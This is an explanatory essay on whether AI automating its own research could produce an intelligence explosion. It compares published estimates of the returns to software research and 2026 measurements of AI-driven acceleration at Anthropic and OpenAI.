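Ord shows that r above one need not lead to infinite growth at a definite date. Because generation times matter so much, Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report them.

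But the condition for acceleration is still that r exceeds one. Rapid progress could also be dangerous without a singularity. If AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, people would face a decade of progress every year. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion, but that one is credible and even a temporary acceleration could be dangerous.

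### Where the ceiling lies

Some sceptics think ceilings are enough to make an explosion doubtful. Newman argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. An invasive species spreads quickly until it fills the available territory, and smartphone sales soared until most customers had a smartphone. Such growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. In the billions of years the Earth has existed, no feedback loop has yet run completely out of control.

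In some of Newman's other examples, the feedback is weak from the beginning rather than stopped by a limit. He imagines a manufacturer that spends $5 million on research to save $300,000 a year. The research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the company can't use the savings to fund ever faster research. The feedback from better chips to chip design was also weak from the beginning.

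The general claim about limits is true, and Ord and the Forethought researchers accept it. But its importance depends on how high the limit is. In a comment below the essay, Newman imagines an AI with an IQ of 180 that designs one with an IQ of 190, which designs one with 195, and so on towards 200. Nothing in the argument favours 200 over a much higher number. One commenter replied that a limit AI reaches in 2200 is little comfort if AI has already wiped out humanity in 2045. Newman answers such objections by saying that many people wrongly treat an explosion as a mathematical certainty, and that he claims only that the loop might converge, which is true.

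AI may also face several ceilings at different levels. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible program for the same chips, and that the best silicon chip might be far below what physics allows. An explosion that began with neural networks on silicon could stop at one of these lower ceilings, well short of the limits of intelligence.

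Early progress may reveal little about where a ceiling is. In the standard equation for an S-curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is 1, a ceiling of 100 slows growth by 1 percent, and a ceiling of a million slows it by 0.0001 percent. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. In Davidson and Houlden's model, by contrast, r starts to fall with the first doubling, and it falls faster when the ceiling is closer. Careful measurements could in principle detect that kind of ceiling early, but nobody knows which kind AI has.

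## Estimating the returns to AI research from past progress

Any forecast of how an explosion would unfold requires a value for r. The available values come from a few studies, each of which compares how fast some kind of software improved with how fast research on it grew. Central estimates for individual fields range from 0.83 to about 3.5, and most of the uncertainty ranges include 1.

### Dividing two growth rates

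The simplest estimate takes three steps:

1. Fix a level of performance, and measure how much less compute a program needs each year to reach it.
2. Measure how fast research effort grew over the same period.
3. Divide the first growth rate by the second.

As with computer chips, the result equals r if both rates have been steady. Ho and Whitfill, whose 2025 essay called for experiments to settle the debate, apply the method to language models. They use figures for OpenAI from after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

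Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 110 percent. Research effort combines compute and people. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 130 percent, and its staff about 2.3-fold, or 85 percent. Ho and Whitfill weight the two by their shares of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59 percent. A fuller calculation, which leaves out staff who do no research and includes pay in shares, gives about 75 percent. With the average of 67 percent, the sum is:

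growth of effort = 0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85% = 115% a year

r = 110% ÷ 115% = 0.96

If AI did all the research, and research effort rose in proportion to software quality, growth with this r would be almost exactly exponential. But small changes in the inputs can move r above or below the threshold of 1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three independent estimates that seem to agree closely, with the compute needed halving every 8, 7½ or 6 months. Dividing the growth rates they imply by the same growth in effort gives r values of 0.90, 0.96 and 1.20.

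Other estimates of efficiency differ far more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects five of them, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher one. The table divides each estimate by 115 percent.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training small language models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
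| Training the largest language models | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Training on text, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| The whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| The whole development process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Matching a given level of ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.4 to 3.6 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from text. The MIRI figure includes post-training and follows only models that reached a given level with less compute than any before them. It also relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as uncertain for models released since 2024.

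The growth of effort is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 analysis found compute spending growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. In the example, the OpenAI figure raises r to 1.08 and the Anthropic figure lowers it to 0.91. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, the amount of compute grew faster than spending, and correcting for that would lower r. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use to run AI systems that help with research. If that amount has grown faster than other research inputs, r is lower still.

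### Chess programs

Computer chess has much better data. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied the open-source program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted each gain in its Elo rating into the extra computing that would have produced the same gain, with about 99 points equal to a doubling of computing. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

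Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The researchers also had 255 measurements of efficiency, enough to fit Jones's equation to the whole history. That fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for an r of only 0.83.

The two answers differ because Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in effort could sustain. With an r of 0.83, effort that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain progress of only about 19 percent a year. On the fitted values, Stockfish improved much faster than that because relatively easy gains were still available, and its progress should have been slowing down. Simply dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of effort attributes those easy gains to the growth in effort, which makes r look almost three times as high.

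The standard error of the chess estimate is 0.15, which leaves some room for an r above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives this estimate the most weight because its data are the best, and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. The estimate's relevance is limited, however, because improving a chess program is a much narrower job than developing a general AI system. Volunteers may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, so progress may partly cause effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this, which could bias r in either direction.

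### Fields with only one growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing in each field. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37 with a median of 1, and kept the values that fit the observed growth. The resulting medians are close to what simple division gives. For computer vision, the median is 1.44 and simple division gives 1.45.

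A field can progress more slowly than another and still have a higher r. Computer vision programs doubled in efficiency every nine months, while SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true, took two years. But r is more than twice as high for SAT solvers, because the published ratios imply that their number of authors grew by only about 8 percent a year, compared with 64 percent for computer vision. The progress figure for SAT solvers is very rough. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another study's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled every two years.

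Ho and Whitfill later used the same method with the number of papers as the measure of effort. They found an r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model figure is about twice the 0.96 estimated from OpenAI's staff and compute, mostly because the two calculations measure effort differently.

The table lists the estimates that have a range. The newest is Tadepalli's, from October 2026. The range for the chess estimate is calculated from its standard error.

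| Field and source | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Includes one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | Yes |
| Linear programming, used in planning problems (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Yes |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Yes |
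| SAT solvers (Erdil and colleagues) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | No |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Papers | 1.89 | Entirely above one | No |
| Mainly language models (Tadepalli) | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95% range) | Yes |

These ranges are too narrow because they assume that both Jones's equation and the chosen measure of effort are correct. A single growth rate per field is not enough to test either assumption. The estimates also cover different kinds of efficiency. The vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a program, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much practice a program needs. The basic feedback loop depends instead on how many AI researchers a chip can run. Epoch AI points out that the threshold is therefore not always an r of exactly one.

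Such estimates can look more certain once other researchers build on them. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, reduces the software results to a default value of 1.25, but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that value.

### From several fields to one best guess

In Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research, Eth and Davidson use this evidence to judge the returns to AI research. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for vision, which they consider more relevant than the 2024 study's estimates for the other four fields. They add a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds, whose efficiency on large problems improved at a median rate of 28 percent a year. Employment in computer programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States both grew by about 7 percent a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about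 4.

They then adjust this estimate upwards twice. Training efficiency leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, and counting these might raise r by up to a factor of two. Better software also makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, which might double r again. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

Finally, they reduce this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, which would not be the case in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. This lower range is the one to compare with the threshold for a software intelligence explosion, which is 1, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Davidson and Houlden's later simulation used a similar but wider range.

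The adjustments matter as much as the data. Without the two upward adjustments, halving an r of 1.4 to allow for fixed chips would give 0.7. The results for algorithms in general also vary more than their median suggests. Nearly half the types of algorithm in that study hardly improved, so their r was close to zero if research effort on them grew. AI has clearly improved faster than those so far, but it could still run out of easy gains after a decade of quick progress.

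### Which way the errors push

Researchers borrow ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which came largely from work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out the academics whose ideas it uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If so, including them would slow the measured growth of effort and raise r. The correction would be small if ideas from outside rarely work in the largest models.

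Measuring research effort by counting papers or people can bias the estimate of r in either direction. If a growing field attracts less able researchers, or a company hires salespeople faster than scientists, the count exaggerates the growth of effort and makes the estimate too low. Better tools have the opposite effect, because each person gets more done. Effort in new fields is especially hard to measure. The published ratio for computer vision implies that the number of authors using deep learning, the method behind today's AI, rose several hundredfold between 2012 and 2022. Some of them had presumably worked on vision before with older methods. If so, effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

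A count of researchers might even have little to do with progress. Erdil and colleagues refitted the figures for the whole US economy that Bloom and colleagues had used, and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But they could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If it had none, a link as strong as the one in the data would still appear by chance about 13 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for chess. Research may still raise productivity, since the count may leave out the researchers who matter.

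**Growing compute** makes r look too high when effort is measured only by the number of researchers. In the first example, counting only OpenAI's staff would give an r of 110 ÷ 85, or 1.29, instead of 0.96. Counts of papers and authors also leave out compute. Progress also required more experiments, so attributing it to researchers alone understates how much harder it has become.

Counting compute as part of research effort corrects the estimate but raises the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill assume an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, with labour making up a third of research input, and so divide their estimates by three. This lowers 1.89 to 0.63 and 1.26 to 0.42, and puts all of their estimates below one. The reduction is too large if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, as Davidson argues.

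More compute can also inflate measured progress, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions save more compute at larger scales. That is why the table of efficiency estimates lists a 1.5-fold gain for small models and a 2.5-fold gain for large ones. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Both results suggest that past data overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

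Simple division also assumes steady progress. If effort grew steadily, it overestimates r when progress was slowing down, as the fitted values for chess imply, and underestimates r when progress was speeding up, because effort was then more than making up for the rising difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On its own, this suggests that r is higher than the simple ratio. But abilities also depend on compute, and research effort may also have grown faster as AI systems began to help.

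The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than r, because many pairs give the same ratio. In the US data, 66 years of observations give about as much information about the two values as three unrelated years would. For computer vision, the median λ is 1.41, but the 90 percent range runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, which comes from estimates of this kind, to estimate that AI progress could reach ten times its current pace in about 17 months.

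### A thousand times the effort

Even if all these measurements were perfect, there would be a larger doubt about whether Jones's equation holds when research effort grows very quickly. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. At AI companies, effort has roughly tripled each year. Once AI can do the research, effort might grow a thousandfold within a few years or less, and there is no data on growth that fast.

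The equation's result for such a jump depends heavily on λ. With the chess value of 0.39, a thousand times the effort makes progress 15 times as fast. With the vision value of 1.41, progress becomes about 17,000 times as fast, so a year's worth would take half an hour, which is absurd because a single experiment can take longer. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even an unlimited number of researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

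The large growth in the number of vision authors doesn't remove this doubt, because it took ten years, which left plenty of time to run experiments and build on earlier results. An intelligence explosion would fit the same increase into much less time.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which software of a given quality can improve only so fast, however much research effort a company adds, and this limit changes as the software gets better. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the factor missing from the earlier equation as "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets many researchers work usefully at the same time. The new equation avoids the absurd result, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Past data may reveal little about the limit if human research never came close to it.

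The equation also treats better AI as more researchers, whereas people who worry about an explosion mostly expect smarter researchers. Nobody knows how many average researchers equal one who is twice as intelligent. If intelligence helps research much more than numbers do, the feedback is stronger than the estimates imply. But if researchers measured progress by intelligence instead of saved compute, past progress would probably look much slower, which would lower r. Ho and Whitfill consider the net effect unclear.

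### Experiments and better records

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data will add little, and propose experiments on two questions. The first is how much software progress comes from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better training data. Experimenters can change the data or the algorithm while holding the other fixed, which isn't possible in a survey of published models. Patel and Han have since done this with small models and found that data contributed more than algorithms. If data accounts for a large share of progress and good data stays scarce, an intelligence explosion is less likely.

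The second question is how much compute researchers need to make discoveries. An experimenter could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they find. This would separate the effect of compute from that of talent, which is hard to do with ordinary records because the best researchers may also get the most chips. Other experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed supply of chips would limit an intelligence explosion less. But a full test needs as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations could run one. Experiments with human researchers also can't show what a thousand times as many AI researchers would do.

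Companies could improve the estimates more cheaply by publishing records they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers. They also ask for total research spending and a price index to adjust it, since ordinary price indexes don't suit a field where computing gets cheaper but wages don't fall. These figures would narrow the range of estimates for r in the recent past, but they wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about the effects of much larger increases in effort.

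One objection to the whole programme is that researchers would learn more by studying the tasks AI must take over before an explosion can start, and what prevents it from doing them. Current systems may need too many examples, fail in unfamiliar situations or be unable to keep learning as they work. Progress on these problems would show how close AI is to doing research without people.

That would help to show when the feedback loop could close, but the loop can still slow down after it closes. Tadepalli's simulation models both, and its results depend most on how fast efficiency grows. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. But the simulation may overstate the importance of efficiency, because it assumes that AI keeps taking over longer tasks at a steady rate relative to its overall progress.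 If one of the obstacles above prevented this, we could not tell from even a precise estimate of r.

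## How strong the feedback is in 2026

The condition that r exceeds one applies once AI does all the research and research effort rises in proportion to software quality. In 2026 people still do part of the work, so a better model may add much less to research effort. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a way to measure this partly automated loop. AI companies and outside evaluators have published many figures on how much AI speeds up their research, but few of those measure the strength of the loop.

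### Three links

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and Cunningham and colleagues multiply the three:

loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

If the product is above one, progress keeps accelerating even when the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. This is called self-sustaining acceleration, and it matches explosive growth as defined here. One of the three factors, the returns to research, is the r in the earlier condition that s × r exceed one. The other two multiply to give s, the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms get 1 percent better.

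They base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so 0.01 points count as a 1 percent gain in capability, and the third elasticity is about 6.5.

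Raising the index by one point thus takes algorithms that are about 15 percent better (1/6.5 = 0.154). Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To keep up the pace as its algorithms improve by another 15 percent, a company then needs 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if the extra point of capability adds that much effort. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research 15 percent more productive.

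### Nine percent a point

Nobody has measured how much each point raises researchers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed about a later model estimated that it made them roughly four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Multiplying 1 by 0.087 and by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56.

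The table repeats the calculation for other gains, using continuously compounded rates.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1 |

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from engineers' impressions of their own work, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, estimates the gain from code output instead. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Kwa argues that on standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive.

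Even if the fourfold gain is accurate, research effort would grow by less, because labour is only one of its inputs. If labour makes up a third of research input and the elasticity of substitution is one, making labour four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3 percent per point over 16 points. The 16-point gap is approximate, because the engineers in the survey were rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

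The result is just as sensitive to r. If r were 1.8, a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough for a self-sustaining loop, and several estimates of r from past progress are higher than 1.8. The calibration therefore makes such a loop look unlikely up to mid-2026, but it can't rule one out.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle link without asking anyone about productivity. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computing implies that one more point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. Those workers do only part of the research, so the method multiplies this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running them. To reach 15 percent per point, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on AI workers under the higher estimate, and all of it under the lower one. No company has published that share.

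However, the feedback has probably been strengthening fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. As companies hand more work to AI, each improvement in AI affects more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues think the middle elasticity is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They leave how and why it changes to further research.

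### A large gain and a growing gain

Reports that AI has made researchers twice or four times as productive describe how much AI helps now. Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to that productivity.

Suppose two companies both have an r of 1. At the first, AI has made research four times as fast, but another point on the index adds only 2 percent to that speed, so the loop strength is 0.13. At the second, AI has made research 1.5 times as fast, and another point adds 20 percent, so the loop strength is 1.3. The first company is well ahead for now, but its progress will slow unless it keeps adding people and chips, while the second company's progress will speed up even if it adds neither.

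Levels can still hint at slopes if they follow a regular pattern. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looks for such a pattern in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Its preferred method is to take the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtract one, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. With each doubling, a speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

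Suppose research effort follows this pattern and the remainder doubles with every four points on the index. When AI has made research twice as fast, the next point adds about 9 percent. At four times as fast it adds 13 percent, and at nine times as fast it adds 15 percent, which is the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. The average over the 16 points leading up to a fourfold gain is less than 8 percent a point. So an average over the past year and a half, like the one Cunningham and colleagues calculate, could be well below what the latest point adds. The four-point doubling is an invented figure, and nobody knows whether the pattern will hold.

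### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes close to measuring the slope. It tests how well AI systems choose experiments, a skill researchers call taste. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours of work on one H100 chip. The system being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs every experiment, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts.

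The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' results with 2.3 times less experimental compute (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The growth of this multiplier matters more here than its current level. Among the leading models, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

Converting this to a gain per point requires knowing how quickly capability rose. METR found that an index of Anthropic's models, similar to Epoch AI's index, has lately risen by about 29 points a year, or 7 points in three months. A doubling over 7 points is a gain of about 10 percent per point. The doubling time is uncertain, from 1.7 to 5 months, so the gain could be from 6 to 17 percent, a range that includes the threshold. The earlier pace, when the index was rising by about 15 points a year, gives 4 percent. This suggests that the middle link of the loop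 has become stronger, though the calculation treats two separate indexes as one scale.

A growing stock of chips can't explain the trend directly, because every model gets the same experimental budget. Companies may have used more compute to train the newer models, but this link concerns what a more capable model does for research, regardless of how it became capable.

There are two reasons for caution. Better taste multiplies only the compute that goes into experiments, so total research effort rises by less. And when Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results, they found that it kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no change in trend. This steady trend is compatible with a fast-rising multiplier if experts' results improve very slowly with extra compute. Experts would then need much more compute to get a slightly better result, so the multiplier can rise sharply while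 results improve at the usual rate.

### How much of the work AI does

Companies' own reports mostly cover how much they use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the figure measures input, and an agent that runs all night on a useless idea adds to it. The figure therefore doesn't support Kahn's description, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), of more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works.

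OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August and that its available compute had grown significantly. With more compute, researchers would run more experiments even if the agents had not improved. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. By November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were finishing 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours.

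In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This figure is closest to the automated share in models of partly automated research. In those models, if r is 1, software alone reaches the threshold only with full automation. Work that Claude leads under supervision is not yet fully automated, and a company can raise the share without a better model by paying to run more agents. The rise from February to August shows how quickly Anthropic is handing over its research, but the feedback loop could still be weak if each further improvement in Claude added little to the total.

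Progress on tests may also overstate how much AI helps research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that AI completes inside companies with estimates based on test scores. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. The two kinds of figure need not agree, because hard tasks inside a company are messier than tests and researchers may delegate the ones they find most tedious. But if the gap keeps widening, each additional point on a test index will help researchers less than the one before.

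### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Other measurements track how fast AI improves. The most detailed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's main figures. Since October 2025, the combined test score of Anthropic's models has risen by about 29 points a year instead of 15, or 1.9 times as fast. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how difficult the tests are.

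METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026, and probably less when the speed-up began. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is five months ahead of "AI 2027", the project's scenario of an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

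But 1.7 is again a level, and the forecast also depends on how fast it will rise. Anthropic's official threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a level too. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks this has already happened and also concludes that superintelligence could arrive within a year, but that second conclusion comes from a simple extrapolation and holds only "if acceleration compounds".

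A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose the loop's strength is 0.56, as in the calibration, and Anthropic keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate. Every 1 percent of progress from those additions leads to another 0.56 percent through better AI, which leads to another 0.31 percent, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 percent, so progress settles at about 2.3 times the pace the same additions would produce without feedback. Better AI would account for most of that progress, but the pace would stop rising, and it would gradually fall if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

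METR considered the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster. It judged that this can't explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses another of METR's findings, that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an early end to the speed-up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up would continue with a fixed supply of chips, because the supply was growing throughout.

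*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause for the speed-up in Anthropic's models, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have begun to train reasoning models by large-scale trial and error, as OpenAI did in 2024. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled at that time, then stayed about the same. Nobody attributed that speed-up to AIs doing research, since agents were still too weak.

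If this is right, the speed-up was a single step. The shape of the curve supports this to some extent, because a self-sustaining loop should make the slope keep rising, and nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break. But there is only about a year of noisy data, and a loop with a feedback strength slightly above one would also look almost straight for that long. Epoch AI found that the earlier speed-up doesn't appear on one measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent trial-and-error training has not focused on working under such limits, which may be why progress on that test stayed on its old trend.

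### Falling loss at OpenAI

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

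Loss reflects training compute, data and algorithms together, so it too measures the outcome of the whole process. But Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore improve its research agents considerably without any change in loss.

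In this case, delayed spending could explain much of the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem around March 2026 let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

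The effect can be strong. Suppose that a company's research and spending would normally lower the loss by 0.05 a year, but for two years it can't put either into a new model, and in the third year it catches up. The loss then stays flat for two years and falls by 0.15 in the third, although neither research nor spending has sped up. To tell a backlog from a feedback loop, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI used for each model and when its researchers made each improvement. Seeing a few more models would also help, because the fast gains from a backlog end once it is used up.

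### How a growth spurt can end

The strength of a feedback loop might rise above one and later fall back below it, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and expect AI to cause one by improving some parts of AI development much more than others.

Suppose that training a model consists of two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI learns to improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45 percent. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5 percent, and no improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Researchers working on that process would keep seeing large efficiency gains, but further gains would eventually have almost no effect on the total.

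A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement has a low limit. If the code that controls the chips already uses half their capacity, perfect code would only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results cheaply, as with code that makes a finished model run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which people can judge only after expensive training.

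The same unevenness could produce an explosion that is hard to see from outside. The loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. AI might become extremely good at those, and at mathematics and programming, but improve slowly at the harder-to-grade work that makes up most of the economy. Economic statistics would then be a poor measure of the loop's strength. Narrow progress could still spread if, for instance, AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

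### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally does the research by itself. They disagreed about what happens after that and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

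All but two participants were comfortable talking about an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research, an inference that fails if r is low. The wording of the interviews may have encouraged this. The definition that Field and colleagues gave participants includes AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", but it also includes exponential growth, which a loop with a strength of exactly one produces. A participant could therefore accept the definition without predicting that the growth rate would keep rising.

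The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some found by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through personal recommendations. The interviews took place before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. In another METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8 percent.

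Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research abilities to themselves. One reason they gave was that using scarce chips for research may be worth more than selling access to these systems. Outsiders would then have even less evidence about the feedback loop as it gets stronger.

### What companies could publish

The records of training compute, staff and spending that Cunningham and colleagues request would mainly improve estimates of r. Other data would bear on the links that depend on AI's current abilities:

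- **Randomised trials of better models.** A company could give some teams a new model, leave others with the old one, and compare their research. This would measure the value of an extra point directly.
- **Research done by AI alone, by people alone and by both together,** at several levels of spending, on real problems in training models.
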